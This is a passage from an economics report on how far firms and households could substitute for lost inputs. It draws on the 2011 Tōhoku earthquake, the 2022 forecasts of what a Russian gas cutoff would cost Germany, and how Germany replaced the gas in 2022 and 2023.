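The type of input also matters. Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, studied large listed companies whose suppliers were hit by natural disasters in the United States. These companies lost substantial output and market value, and they lost more when the supplier made specialised inputs. Their other suppliers, which had not been hit directly, also lost sales, but according to Carvalho and colleagues' summary of the paper, only when the missing input was hard to replace. In a VoxEU column, Barrot and Sauvagnat suggest that the results plausibly extend to other sudden problems at a single firm, such as strikes.

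### Why the national losses were small

Carvalho and colleagues estimate that the disaster lowered Japan's GDP growth by 0.47 percentage points in the following year. In their model, the loss would have been 0.21 points without supply links between the disaster area and the rest of the country, so losses that spread through those links account for more than half of the total. A loss of 0.47 points is small relative to GDP, but it is most of a normal year's growth in Japan, where growth had averaged 0.6 per cent a year over the previous decade.

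The disruption was short. Adding up the monthly shortfalls in the table, the Japanese-owned car plants lost about two months of normal output, or 17 per cent of a year's production. If such plants made up 1 per cent of an economy, and nothing else changed, annual GDP would fall by 0.17 per cent. If their output had stayed at its May level for a whole year, GDP would have fallen by 0.59 per cent, even with the same σ. (Both figures are illustrations, not estimates for the United States.)

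The earthquake also hit few firms directly. The four worst-hit Japanese prefectures produced only 4.6 per cent of the country's output. In the United States, firms that relied heavily on Japanese inputs were a small part of the economy, and total manufacturing output fell by only about 1 percentage point. The loss would have been larger if the earthquake had struck a region that more firms depended on. Carvalho and colleagues used their model to forecast the effect of an earthquake in Tōkai, a centre of Japanese manufacturing. They estimated a more than 10 per cent chance, over 30 years, of one that lowers GDP growth by up to 2.17 percentage points.

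The small national losses are therefore weak evidence that firms could adapt. GDP would have fallen by about as much if the affected firms could hardly substitute at all, as long as there were few of them and their parts came back within months. A sudden shortage of something that most firms use would not be limited to a few firms or a few months.

### How slowly trade adjusts

Japanese supply recovered too quickly to show how long buyers take to change suppliers, so we turn to evidence from tariffs. *The Long and Short (Run) of Trade Elasticities* (Boehm, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar, 2023) examines how trade responds to changes in "most favoured nation" tariffs, the standard rates that a country charges partners with which it has no special trade deal. A change in these rates probably has little to do with the sales of any one exporter that pays them.

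In a 2020 working paper, Boehm, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar found that trade had an elasticity of -0.76 with respect to tariffs in the short run, which they define as the year after the change. The long-run elasticity was about -2, and trade took seven to ten years to reach it. If a tariff makes imports 10 per cent more expensive, trade falls by about 7 per cent in the first year, less than half of the eventual fall of about 17 per cent.

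These elasticities are closer to a price elasticity of demand than to σ, since they include buyers who simply buy less. Tariffs also leave the old supplier available at a higher price. A factory that can't get its parts at all has a much stronger reason to find a new supplier quickly, so seven to ten years is probably too long for an emergency. But the economists infer from the slow adjustment that the cost of changing exports rises steeply with the size of the change. If so, a new supplier replacing a missing input within weeks would face much higher costs than one expanding over several years.

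## The forecasts of March 2022 for a German gas cutoff

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and Germans were soon arguing over whether their country could do without Russian gas. The economists who studied the Tōhoku earthquake had output figures to work from, but those in the German debate had to forecast how far firms and households would replace gas before anyone had tried. Their estimates of the loss from a cutoff ranged from less than 1 per cent to 12 per cent of a year's output.

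### Germany's dependence on Russian gas

Gas met about 27 per cent of Germany's energy needs in 2021. *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022) put Russia's share of German gas use at 55 per cent in 2020, while *Economic Consequences of a Sudden Stop of Energy Imports* (Krebs, 2022) put it at 47 per cent in 2021. *A potential sudden stop of energy imports from Russia* (Berger, Bialek and colleagues, 2022) cited official data in which Russia supplied 30 per cent of German gas imports. Germany passed much of its Russian gas on to its neighbours, which probably explains part of the difference between these figures (an inference).

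Germany could import oil and coal from other countries by ship, but its gas came by pipeline. It had no terminal for liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled to a liquid so that ships can carry it. The European Union had bought 155 billion cubic metres of gas from Russia in 2021. The International Energy Agency estimated that the EU could get about 10 billion more through pipelines from elsewhere and, realistically, 20 billion more as LNG.

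Bachmann and eight other economists published their forecast on 7 March. Russia supplied 55 per cent of Germany's gas, and they assumed that other suppliers would replace only 5 of those 55 percentage points within a year. Power stations burned almost 20 per cent of Germany's gas and could switch to coal. Households, services and industry would then be short by 30 per cent of the country's normal gas use.

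### How Bachmann and colleagues reached 3 per cent

The nine economists started with a model that one of them, David Baqaee, had built with Emmanuel Farhi. It covers 40 countries plus the rest of the world, divides each economy into 30 sectors, and uses statistics on what every sector buys from every other. They made imports from Russia prohibitively expensive for the whole EU and did not let workers or machines move between sectors. The two elasticities that matter most are the one between a sector's purchased inputs and its own labour and capital, and the one among the purchased inputs. When the economists lowered these from 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.05 each, Germany's loss rose only from 0.19 to 0.26 per cent of gross national expenditure (GNE).

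GNE is all spending by a country's households, firms and government, including spending on imports. Bachmann and colleagues preferred it to GDP because people can afford less when imported gas gets more expensive, even if the country produces as much as before.

The small losses in the model seem to be weak evidence about the effects of a physical shortage, though. Its trade barriers stop only Russian goods, so other countries can still sell Germany more energy at a higher price. In 2022, pipelines and terminals limited how much gas could arrive at any price. The model's data also combine gas with electricity and water supply.

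The economists therefore added a simpler calculation with the CES formula. They assumed a 30 per cent cut in gas and a σ of 0.1, and got a loss of 2.3 per cent of GNE, or about €900 per person.

Bachmann and colleagues based their choice of 0.1 on studies of how gas demand responds to price. A review of the literature found an average price elasticity for gas of -0.18 in the short run (within a year) and -0.68 in the long run. A study of household gas bills found elasticities between -0.17 and -0.2, and a study of British manufacturers found -0.16. To be cautious, Bachmann and colleagues chose a value smaller in magnitude than any of these.

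In the CES formula, the price elasticity equals σ as long as the price and quantity of the other inputs stay the same. The published estimates may also count firms that closed and households that went without heat, in which case they overstate σ. The estimates also allow up to a year for people to respond. Both points are inferences. Bachmann and colleagues warned that σ is hard to measure for changes this large.

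The next table shows how much the loss depends on it, applying the formula to a 30 per cent cut in an input with a 1 per cent share. Of the losses in the table, the economists published only the 2.3 per cent figure.

| σ | Output lost | Share of spending on gas afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 11.3% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 20% |
| 0.18 | 0.9% | 5% |

At σ = 0.05, the loss roughly matches the most pessimistic forecasts. In the first section, the same elasticity gave a loss of 2.7 per cent for a 20 per cent cut, so raising the cut to 30 per cent makes the loss about four times as large.

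Bachmann and colleagues did test an elasticity of 0.04, but for a 10 per cent cut in oil, gas and coal combined, which produced a loss of 1.5 per cent. They called lower values "nonsensical" because of the prices they imply. At σ = 0, the owners of the remaining gas would receive the whole national income and wages would fall to zero. A σ of 0.05 is hardly more believable, since gas then takes 90 per cent of all spending in the table above. This is a good argument as long as people can bid for gas. If the government hands it out at a fixed price, spending on gas no longer reflects how badly firms need it (an inference).

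The top of the forecast range, a 3 per cent loss, included a safety margin, which the economists have explained in two ways. In the March appendix they doubled the 1.5 per cent loss in case supply chains made things worse. Moll and colleagues later wrote that they had rounded 2.3 per cent up to 3 to allow for effects they had left out, such as falling demand. But in March they had said the loss would stay below 3 per cent provided the government and the central bank cushioned any fall in demand, so a reader at the time would not have known that the margin was meant to cover such a fall.

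### A shortcut based on spending

Bachmann and colleagues also derived an approximation that requires neither σ nor a map of supply chains:

Δlog GNE ≈ s × Δlog m + ½ × Δs × Δlog m

Here s is spending on gas imports as a share of GNE before the cutoff, Δs is the rise in that share, and Δlog m is the log change in the quantity imported. Small log changes are close to percentage changes, but a 30 per cent cut is a log change of -0.357.

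The first term multiplies the lost gas by its old share of spending. This understates the loss because gas becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer, so the second term adds half of the rise in that share. The sum is the lost gas multiplied by the average of the old and new shares.

Moll and colleagues give an example in which gas imports fall by 30 per cent and their share of GNE rises from 1.2 to 4.8 per cent. The first term is 1.2 per cent × -0.357, or -0.43 per cent. The second is half of 3.6 per cent × -0.357, or -0.64 per cent. The total loss is about 1 per cent of GNE.

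The approximation also holds in the model with 30 sectors, where supply chains affect the result only through Δs. If a lack of gas stopped one industry after another, firms would bid up the price of what was left, and the sharp rise in spending on gas would increase Δs. We can therefore check a forecast by working out the spending it implies. For a loss of 12 per cent, the share would have to rise to about 70 per cent of GNE, by this report's own calculation from the formula.

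Moll and colleagues give 20 per cent as an example of an unreasonably large share. As the table shows, their scenario of a 2.3 per cent loss implies a share of 20 per cent, so it was at the limit of what they considered plausible. The approximation gives a loss of nearly 4 per cent for that scenario, which is too high because most of the rise in the share comes towards the end of the cut.

### Krebs's forecast of up to 12 per cent

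In a report that he wrote in April and revised by July, Krebs, an economist at the University of Mannheim, argued in detail that the loss would be much larger. According to Moll and colleagues, the German trade union federation paid for the report. Krebs considered an embargo beginning in May 2022 and lasting at least a year.

Krebs assumed that Germany would lose 430 terawatt-hours (TWh) of Russian gas, replace 140 TWh with other imports and save 105 TWh in the energy sector. The remaining shortage of 185 TWh was 20 per cent of normal use, compared with 30 per cent in the March forecast by Bachmann and colleagues.

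Krebs's forecast was more pessimistic partly because manufacturers would have to make most of the cuts. German rules give households priority in a shortage, and he expected homes and other buildings to save only 55 TWh. Manufacturers would have to save the other 130 TWh, which was 53 per cent of the gas they used.

Krebs then estimated that production processes that depend on gas account for about 5 per cent of GDP. Studies of German industry suggested that between 4 and 15 per cent of these processes could switch fuel quickly, or up to a third with time-consuming investment. Krebs assumed 20 per cent. The remaining processes would need gas in fixed proportion to their output, and would lack 81 of the 196 TWh they needed, or 41 per cent. Since they produce about 4 per cent of GDP, losing 41 per cent of their output would roughly equal the 1.6 per cent of GDP that he reports as the direct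 loss.

Krebs expected no loss of output if manufacturers lost up to a fifth of their gas, so he did not assume σ = 0 throughout. That forecast is more optimistic than the CES formula gives at any elasticity.

To include the damage to other firms, he multiplied the 1.6 per cent by 2 to 5, which gave 3.2 to 8 per cent. He then added 2 to 4 per cent for falling demand, for a total of 5.2 to 12 per cent. In a milder scenario, with 190 TWh of replacement imports, the total was 3.2 to 7 per cent. By his figures, the losses in Germany's two worst years since the Second World War were 5.6 per cent (2009) and 4.9 per cent (2020).

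Only 1.6 percentage points of the 12 per cent come from the plants that run short of gas. Knock-on losses account for 6.4 points and falling demand for 4.

### Cascading effects

Krebs's multiplier represents cascading effects, the losses that spread from the firms hit first to their customers and then further down the supply chain. How far the losses spread depends on σ at each stage of the chain.

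Suppose a chemical company's output falls by 40 per cent, and each firm further down the supply chain spends 5 per cent of its budget on the previous firm's product. If σ = 0 throughout the chain, every firm loses 40 per cent of its output. According to the CES formula, at σ = 0.05 the direct customers lose 30 per cent, their customers 18 per cent and the next firms 6 per cent. At σ = 0.2 the direct customers lose 7 per cent, their customers 0.4 per cent and the rest almost nothing. Stocks at each firm would delay these losses, and the Le Chatelier principle suggests that the losses would spread further in the first weeks of a shortage than a year later.

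Krebs argued that Germany's gas-intensive companies make specialised goods that their customers cannot quickly import. Bachmann and colleagues expected firms to import products that take a lot of gas to make. Both can be right about different goods, because a bulk chemical such as ammonia is the same wherever it comes from, while a part or compound made for one customer may have no other supplier.

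The Tōhoku earthquake offers some evidence on the size of the multiplier. In Carvalho and colleagues' model, supply links more than doubled Japan's loss, from which a multiplier of about 2.2 can be inferred. That is near the bottom of Krebs's range, but it is an average over a year. For several months, the Japanese-owned factories in the United States lost output roughly in proportion to their missing parts.

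Krebs also discussed a contrary finding from the same study, that Japanese firms in areas with power shortages did about as well as firms elsewhere. He replied that Japan's shortage was much milder than the gas shortage he was considering, and that he had already assumed manufacturers could save a fifth of their gas without any loss.

### The other forecasts

The table compares the main forecasts. Moll and colleagues, who were a party to the dispute, are the source for the losses forecast by Prognos, the IMK, Hüther, the Bundesbank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Krebs is the source for the methods of the IMK, the Bundesbank and the joint forecast. A dash means that neither source gives the detail.

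| Forecast | Scenario | Horizon | Assumed substitution | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachmann and colleagues | Russian energy stops; 30% less gas | First year | σ = 0.1 for gas | 0.5–3% of GDP |
| Krebs, baseline | Manufacturers lose 53% of their gas | One year | 20% of processes switch fuel, the rest cannot | 5.2–12% of GDP |
| Krebs, milder | Manufacturers lose 33% of their gas | One year | Same | 3.2–7% of GDP |
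| Prognos | Russian gas stops | — | — | 12% |
| IMK | Russian gas stops | — | Simulation of falling demand | 6% |
| Hüther | Gas embargo | Two and a half years | — | 2.5–3 million more unemployed |
| Bundesbank | Russian gas stops | — | Sectors weighted by gas use; demand effects added | 5.1% of GDP |
| Joint forecast of five institutes | Russian gas stops; 190 TWh replaced | — | 10% of processes switch fuel | Supply-side loss similar to Krebs's, he says |
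| IMF, three studies | Russian gas stops | — | — | Up to 3% of GDP |

A business association paid for the study by Prognos, a consultancy. Trade unions largely finance the IMK, a research institute, and industry finances the IW, the institute that Michael Hüther heads. Germany had a labour force of about 47 million, so the increase in unemployment that Hüther forecast would have raised the unemployment rate by more than 5 percentage points. The headline of his interview was a prediction of two and a half years of standstill.

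Some of the high estimates had no funding from interest groups. The Bundesbank estimated a loss of 5.1 per cent, which is above the March range, and IMFS, a research institute in Frankfurt, reports that Berger and colleagues thought the damage could match that of the financial crisis or the pandemic. In a survey that spring, most academic economists in Europe expected an EU ban on Russian gas to lower German growth by no more than 5 percentage points a year. They were asked to assume that the government would offset the costs with well-targeted spending.

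Russia's gas cutoff in the summer of 2022 had a moderate effect on German output, according to *Sudden Stop* (2024), a statistical study of the German gas market.

### What divided the forecasts

Krebs forecast a larger loss than Bachmann even though he assumed a smaller shortage. They disagreed on who would bear it. If gas goes to whoever values it most, a household that can turn down its heating frees gas for a factory that can't do without it. Krebs instead expected a government agency to ration industry while households kept most of their supply. He concluded that models with competitive markets did not apply and that past price elasticities were unlikely to help.

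The CES formula shows how much this matters. Manufacturers used about 27 per cent of Germany's gas, so their gas accounted for roughly 0.27 per cent of total spending. If they lose 53 per cent of it and no other users give up gas to make up for it, output falls by 12.8 per cent at σ = 0.1, the value that Bachmann and colleagues considered cautious, and by 1.3 per cent at σ = 0.2. Neither side made this calculation. At σ = 0.1, however, manufacturers would value gas at almost 500 times its old price. A government that saw factories closing on that scale might well have asked households to give up more gas.

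The two sides also disagreed about σ itself. Bachmann and colleagues used studies that count any response within a year as short-run. Krebs thought production might need inputs in nearly fixed proportions for a few months and possibly up to a year. Neither had an estimate for the first weeks. Both reported losses for a whole year, which can hide severe losses at the start.

Falling demand was a third source of disagreement. Bachmann and colleagues left it out and relied on the government and the central bank to prevent it, while Krebs added as much as 4 percentage points to the loss. His figure came from simulations of an embargo on coal, oil and gas together, so it was probably too high for gas alone. Adding it to the supply loss may also count some damage twice, because a recession reduces the need for gas (an inference). Krebs called the sum a rough approximation. Moll and colleagues cite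 two later studies that included falling demand, one estimating a total loss below 3 per cent of GDP and the other a loss of up to 3.4 per cent.

### Managers and politicians against the economists

Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on a television talk show on 27 March that the economists' forecast was wrong, and he called it "honestly irresponsible" to rely on mathematical models that didn't really work. He said everyone he knew in business was certain that whole branches of industry would shut down.

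Four days later Martin Brudermüller, the chief executive of BASF, warned in a newspaper interview that a cutoff could cause Germany's worst crisis since the end of the Second World War. "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?" he asked. BASF is the world's largest chemical producer and depended heavily on Russian gas.

Managers like Brudermüller knew their plants far better than the economists did. The economists replied that a country can use less gas even if a particular plant cannot, which is the micro-to-macro argument from the first section. Within two weeks of their forecast, they added an appendix of cases in which people had found substitutes under pressure, including Japan after China restricted exports of rare earths, and several from the two world wars. These cases show that people can find substitutes that nobody expected, but because they were chosen for their success,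 we can't use them to estimate how often people fail or how long it takes to find a substitute.

Moll and colleagues also point out that BASF was saying as early as March that half its normal gas supply would be enough. In July it told investors that its main site at Ludwigshafen could keep running on as little as 50 per cent of its maximum gas demand. This undermines the claim that any cut would be ruinous. It also suggests that there was a threshold below which the site might have to close altogether, which would be worse than a loss in fixed proportions. In Krebs's baseline, manufacturers as a whole kept only 47 per cent of their gas, just below that level. (The comparison is an inference.)

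Moll and colleagues accuse business leaders of exaggerating their dependence on gas to protect their access to cheap supplies. They also argue that studies funded by interest groups made the range of forecasts so wide that politicians could dismiss every forecast. In May Jörg Kukies, the chancellor's chief economic adviser, said nobody would ever be able to tell whether the effect on GDP was 2 or 10 per cent.

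Their complaint about motives may be fair, but the uncertainty did not come only from lobbying. In the March appendix, Bachmann and colleagues had written that any estimate was "necessarily subject to a large degree of uncertainty" because the elasticity of substitution, σ, was so hard to measure. In their formula, a 30 per cent cut reduces output by about 2 per cent if σ is 0.1 and by 11 per cent if it is 0.05. No study available that spring had measured σ for a loss of that size.

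## How Germany replaced Russian gas in 2022 and 2023

Germany never chose to embargo Russian gas, but Russia cut off its supply between June and September 2022. Germany got through the following winter without a gas shortage or a deep recession. But other countries supplied far more replacement gas than either side of the embargo debate had assumed in the spring. Firms and households therefore had a smaller gap to close than forecast, so the outcome is only indirect evidence of how they would have coped with the larger one.

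### A cutoff in stages

Gas supply had begun to tighten in 2021. According to Moll and colleagues, the Russian gas company Gazprom withheld almost 20 per cent of its usual pipeline deliveries to Europe that year and kept Germany's largest storage site, Rehden, almost empty. The wholesale gas price rose from under €20 per megawatt-hour at the start of the year to nearly €150 in December. In spring 2022 Russia stopped deliveries to Poland and Bulgaria, which had refused to pay in roubles, and shut the Yamal pipeline, which runs through Poland to Germany.

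In mid-June 2022 Russia cut the flow through Nord Stream 1, the main pipeline to Germany, to 40 per cent of capacity, then to about 20 per cent, and on 31 August to zero. On 26 September underwater explosions destroyed the pipeline. This probably made planning easier for firms, because they no longer had to wonder whether cheap gas would return by spring.

Unlike manufacturers hit by the Tōhoku earthquake, German firms had warning. They had faced high gas prices for about nine months when Russia first reduced flows through Nord Stream 1, and they had another eleven weeks before the flow stopped.

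### Where the missing gas came from

Moll and colleagues compare the period from July 2022 to March 2023 with the same months in 2019–21. The table gives each change as a share of Germany's gas consumption in the earlier period.

| Change | Share of former consumption |
|---|---|
| Russian gas lost | 41% |
| Extra gas put into storage | 10% |
| Extra gas from other countries | 33% |
| Reduction in consumption | 20% |

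The first two rows add up to 51 per cent and the last two to 53, presumably because the figures come from different data sets. The loss of 41 per cent is smaller than the 55 per cent in the March debate, partly because the comparison covers the heating season, when Germans use the most gas. Russian deliveries had also fallen before March 2022, which lowers the starting point.

Other suppliers replaced about four-fifths of the lost gas. In the March forecast, Bachmann and his co-authors had assumed that other suppliers would replace only 5 points of Russia's 55 per cent share within a year. They expected power stations to save almost 20 more points by burning coal, which left a shortage of 30 per cent. Krebs had assumed that other suppliers would replace about a third of the Russian gas.

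Norway made the largest contribution, with extra gas equal to 16 per cent of Germany's former consumption. LNG from the United States, Qatar and elsewhere added 13 per cent. Most of it landed at terminals in Belgium, the Netherlands and France and continued to Germany by pipeline. Germany had started planning its own terminals right after the invasion. The first opened at Wilhelmshaven on 17 December 2022, less than ten months after the invasion but more than three months after Nord Stream 1 had stopped. By the end of March 2023, the new terminals had brought in gas equal to only about 3 per cent of former consumption.

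Germany could switch suppliers this quickly because the ships, the pipelines and its neighbours' terminals already existed, and because it had the money to outbid other buyers. European importers offered extremely high prices to attract LNG cargoes bound for other markets, and Europe imported 470 terawatt-hours (TWh) more LNG than in the same months of 2019–21. Asian LNG imports fell from 1,640 to 1,330 TWh, although Moll and colleagues can't tell how much of this was due to the price and how much to a slow recovery from the pandemic. EU gas consumption fell by 18 per cent, including in countries that had bought little from Russia, which freed more gas for Germany.

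People in other countries therefore did part of Germany's adjusting. We can infer that an input would be much harder to replace if every country lost it at once, because none would have any to sell.

Consumption fell by 20 per cent, while imports fell by only about 8 per cent of former consumption. Germany was also filling its storage sites as a buffer for the winter, and they were full by early November. If it had treated its storage as it did in a normal year, it would have needed to save only about half as much gas (another inference).

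### Who used less gas, and when

The next table breaks down the fall in consumption and compares it with a prediction that Bachmann and his co-authors made in early August 2022, a few weeks before Nord Stream 1 stopped.

| User | July 2022–March 2023 | Same months, 2019–21 | Fall | Predicted fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 276 TWh | 373 TWh | 26% | 26% |
| Households and small businesses | 281 TWh | 339 TWh | 17% | 16% |
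| Power stations | 85 TWh | 87 TWh | 2% | 45% |
| Total | 642 TWh | 799 TWh | 20% | 25% |

The prediction for industry was exactly right, but it was a weaker test than it seems because market data that Moll posted later that August already showed industrial demand 26 per cent below normal.

Power stations switched from gas to coal far less than almost everyone in the debate had predicted. Germany did generate more electricity from coal, but it was needed to cover a shortage of electricity from other sources. Maintenance problems shut down many French nuclear reactors, a drought reduced hydroelectric power across Europe, and Germany had closed three reactors of its own at the end of 2021. Together these left the EU short of about 7 per cent of its electricity supply, so gas-fired power stations had to keep running. How far the prediction missed depends on the baseline. Ruhnau, Stiewe and colleagues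 (2023), in *Natural gas savings in Germany during the 2022 energy crisis*, found that power stations used 44 per cent less gas in July 2022, the month of their largest saving, than trends and seasons would predict.

Ruhnau and colleagues estimated how much gas industry, and households and small businesses, would have used each month without the crisis, given the temperature, the season and earlier trends. Industry was already using 4 per cent less than estimated in September 2021, when gas prices had begun to surge, and 27 per cent less by October 2022. Households and small businesses made their first substantial savings in March 2022, when they used 10 per cent less. Their savings peaked at 28 per cent in September, but this was not much gas because few people heat their homes that month. Over the second half of 2022, total consumption was 23 per cent below the estimate.

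The changes came in roughly this order:

| When | What changed | Kind of adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Ammonia plants cut production as gas prices rise | Lost output |
| March 2022 | Households heat less | Lower comfort |
| Summer 2022 | BASF replaces German ammonia with imports | Imported product |
| Summer 2022 to early 2023 | Factories convert boilers from gas to oil | New fuel |
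| July 2022 to March 2023 | Norway and LNG exporters send more gas | New supplier |
| Early November 2022 | Gas storage is full | Buffer |
| 17 December 2022 | First German LNG terminal opens | New supplier |
| By December 2022 | Energy-intensive output is down nearly 20% | Lost output |

How quickly a firm could change fuel depended on its equipment. The Veltins brewery said it could switch its boilers from gas to oil within a few hours. Schoellershammer, a paper maker, announced in the summer that it would replace half its gas by converting a boiler to oil, which would take until early January. Würth, which makes screws, expected to need up to a year to convert some of its ovens to electricity. Nordzucker had converted more than 80 per cent of its German sugar production back to oil by late August.

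These firms are among 36 cases that Moll collected on Twitter during the crisis to rebut the claim that substitution was impossible. The cases do rebut that claim, but many are only announcements of what a firm could do if it had to, and the list has the same bias towards successes as the March appendix.

### How much of industry's saving was lost output

Production fell by close to 20 per cent in the energy-intensive industries (chemicals, metals, paper, refining, and glass and ceramics) and only slightly in the others. The energy-intensive industries accounted for 16.4 per cent of industrial production in 2015, so their decline reduced the total by about 3 per cent. If industry as a whole had needed gas in fixed proportion to its output, the 26 per cent cut in gas would have reduced the total by 26 per cent.

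Moll and colleagues see this as evidence against the cascading effects that industry had warned about. Krebs (2023) interprets the same figures differently in *The Energy Crisis in Germany and the Design of a Resilient Energy System*, saying that such a large drop in energy-intensive output "does not suggest that there has been much substitution". He cites an analysis by the research institutes that prepare forecasts for the German government. The institutes attributed only a third of industry's gas saving in 2022 to other fuels and greater efficiency, and two-thirds to lower production.

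The two readings are compatible. Xpert.Digital, a business blog, reports that the energy-intensive industries use about three-quarters of the energy in German manufacturing. We infer that, if they use a similar share of its gas, cutting their output by 20 per cent saves 15 per cent of industrial gas, more than half of what industry saved. Many individual plants may have had a σ close to zero, as their managers had said. The economy could still save gas with little loss of output, because the plants that cut back used a lot of gas to make a small part of total output.

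*Rapid Assessment of Economic Vulnerability using Firm-Product-Level Data* (Mueller 2025) shows that manufacturers' gas use was concentrated in relatively few products. Mueller and Matthias Mertens had studied this in 2022 for the German Council of Economic Experts, combining surveys of manufacturers' products with surveys of their energy use. Making 300 of about 1,600 products used 310 of the 350 TWh of gas that manufacturers consumed in a year, or 89 per cent. Making 48 of those 300 used half of the 310 TWh.

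They then asked which of the 300 products Germany could buy abroad. For each one, they divided German consumption by the volume of world trade, leaving out exports from Russia and from Europe, which faced the same gas shortage. The median ratio was 13 per cent. They picked the 72 products that used more gas per euro of sales than the median product and were easier to import. If Germany had stopped making all 72, it would have saved 26 per cent of manufacturers' gas and lost €36 billion in sales, or about €11 billion in value added, roughly 0.3 per cent of German GDP. They assumed that no plant would replace any gas with another fuel.

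The Halle research institute IWH (2022), where Müller heads a department, expected no major interruptions to German supply chains as long as firms imported these products. But world trade figures measure what other buyers already purchase. They don't show how much more foreign plants could make, or how many weeks German firms would need to find suppliers and ship the goods (an inference).

Ammonia shows how this worked. Fertiliser makers need a lot of it, and gas is the raw material, so ammonia producers can't simply switch to oil. Ammonia production took about 6 per cent of the gas used by German industry. When gas prices soared, BASF made much less ammonia at Ludwigshafen. It made more at its other plants, including in the United States, where gas was much cheaper, and bought some from other countries. Moll also cites a study which found that German fertiliser production remained remarkably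 stable because of the imported ammonia.

The Japanese-owned factories in the United States couldn't do this in 2011 because they needed specialised parts. German ammonia producers also had some practice, having cut output in September and October 2021 and raised it again in November, when ammonia prices rose faster than gas prices.

The evidence against cascading effects is good but incomplete. When Moll and colleagues finished their paper, the statistics office had not yet published gas use by industry for 2022, so they couldn't check directly whether output had fallen in industries that lost no gas. Krebs points out that forecasters had expected manufacturing to grow faster than GDP in 2022, so production in the other industries might have grown without the cutoff instead of staying flat.

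### Households and the relief scheme

Households saved gas mostly by heating less. Many Germans have fixed-price gas contracts and get one bill a year, so the savings of March 2022 came before most of them paid more. Ruhnau and colleagues think the invasion itself may explain the sudden drop, through public attention and ethical concerns. A study of more than 100,000 apartment buildings by the research institute DIW also traced more of the savings to political motives than to prices, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Solidarity topped high prices as main driver of heating savings during 2022 energy crisis*. One inference is that people may not make the same effort in a shortage that no enemy caused.

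Ruhnau and colleagues also give rough price elasticities. They put the elasticity at -0.16 for small consumers, who in November 2022 used 21 per cent less gas than expected while paying 130 per cent more, and at -0.04 for industry, which in September used 23 per cent less at almost six times the old price. They divide the percentage change in use by the percentage change in price, which makes the response to a very large price rise look small. Calculated from log changes, as the estimate for oil in 1973 was, the elasticities are about -0.28 and -0.15. Both sets of figures include any savings that people made for reasons other than price.

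By autumn, more households were signing contracts at the new prices, and the government looked for a way to help them without encouraging them to use more gas. An expert commission proposed the "gas price brake", which paid each household a fixed sum instead of capping the price. The sum was 80 per cent of the household's past consumption multiplied by the difference between the current price and 12 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh).

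Moll and colleagues illustrate this with a household that used 10,000 kWh a year when gas cost 5 cents per kWh, and now pays 25 cents. Without help, its annual bill would rise from €500 to €2,500. The scheme pays it €1,040, so it owes €1,460 if it uses as much gas as before. If it uses 20 per cent less, it owes €960, which is €500 less. With a price cap of 12 cents, the same reduction would save it only €240.

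Moll and colleagues consider this a model for future crises, though they have some stake in it, since two of their co-authors from March sat on the commission. The design is sensible, but it can't explain the savings from March to September 2022, because the commission only started work in October. The government also cut value-added tax on gas from 19 to 7 per cent at about the same time, which weakened the incentive to save gas.

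### The mild winter

Krebs names two main pieces of luck that spared Germany a worse crisis, the mild winter and weak demand for gas in Asia. The institutes he cites found that total gas use fell 17 per cent from 2021 to 2022, and attributed 6 of those percentage points to warmer weather.

Comparing 2022 with 2021 exaggerates the effect, because 2021 was Germany's coldest year since 2013. Moll and colleagues instead compare 2022 with the long-term trend, using heating degree days, which measure how far the temperature falls below 18°C and for how long. Germans used 142 TWh less gas in 2022 than they would have in a typical year, and the weather explains only 18 TWh of this. October was unusually warm, but storage was almost full by then and had little room for the gas saved. December was colder than usual, but Germans used 107 TWh, less than the 123 TWh that would be normal at that temperature.

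Ruhnau and colleagues also found large savings after allowing for temperature, so the weather can't account for most of the fall in gas use. But a winter as cold as 2021 would have been a problem, because it would have added about 61 TWh to demand, a quarter of what German storage can hold.

### What the cutoff cost

German GDP grew by almost 2 per cent in 2022, but it fell by 0.4 per cent in the fourth quarter and then stagnated. Whether this was a recession depends on revisions to the data. The further fall in the first quarter of 2023 was 0.1 per cent in the September 2023 draft by Moll and colleagues and 0.03 per cent in the November version.

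Spending on gas rose from about 1 per cent of gross national expenditure to about 4 per cent at its peak. We can use this rise to roughly estimate σ, which nobody had been able to measure in March. In the CES formula, if a 20 per cent cut in gas raises its share of spending from 1 to 4 per cent, σ is about 0.14 and output falls by about 0.5 per cent. With the 30 per cent shortage in the March forecast, output would have fallen by a little over 1 per cent at the same σ.

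These calculations are inferences, and they overstate how easily the economy replaced gas. The estimate covers nine months that followed almost a year of rising prices, so σ was probably lower in the first weeks. It also counts a cold living room or an idle chemical plant as substitution. Still, the estimate suggests that the value of 0.1 that Bachmann and his co-authors chose in March was a reasonable guess for the period they had in mind.

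Krebs objects that the path of GDP alone can't show how much output Germany lost to the crisis, because that depends on what GDP would have been without it. Moll and colleagues accept that the loss isn't the same as the observed change in GDP, but argue that it can't have been anywhere near 12 per cent. Actual growth was close to zero, so for a loss that large the economy would have had to grow by about 12 per cent without the cutoff, which they call "clearly absurd".

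Krebs bases his own estimate on the forecast that five research institutes published in spring 2022, when they expected a strong recovery from the pandemic. He finds a one-year output loss of 4.3 per cent. The same method gives 2.5 per cent for the pandemic in 2020 and 5.8 per cent for the financial crisis.

The 4.3 per cent seems to be the gap at the end of the year, although one of his footnotes describes it as the sum of four quarterly gaps. The result for the pandemic fits this reading. GDP fell by more than 4 per cent in 2020 as a whole but had partly recovered by the last quarter, when the gap was 2.5 per cent. Krebs also puts the cost of the energy crisis at €100 billion, which is about 2.8 per cent of Germany's 2021 GDP. If that is the loss over the whole year, it is the better figure to set against the spring forecasts, and it falls just inside the March range of 0.5 to 3 per cent.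 (This is an inference. Krebs does not make the comparison.)

Krebs's estimate includes all the war's effects on the German economy, such as greater uncertainty and the higher interest rates that followed inflation. It would also be too high if the institutes had been too optimistic about the recovery. Krebs considers other explanations, including supply-chain problems, lockdowns in China and more sick leave, and finds that none fits the timing. He thinks his figure may be too low, because the institutes had already allowed for some of the rise in energy prices. Government spending also reduced the economic damage.

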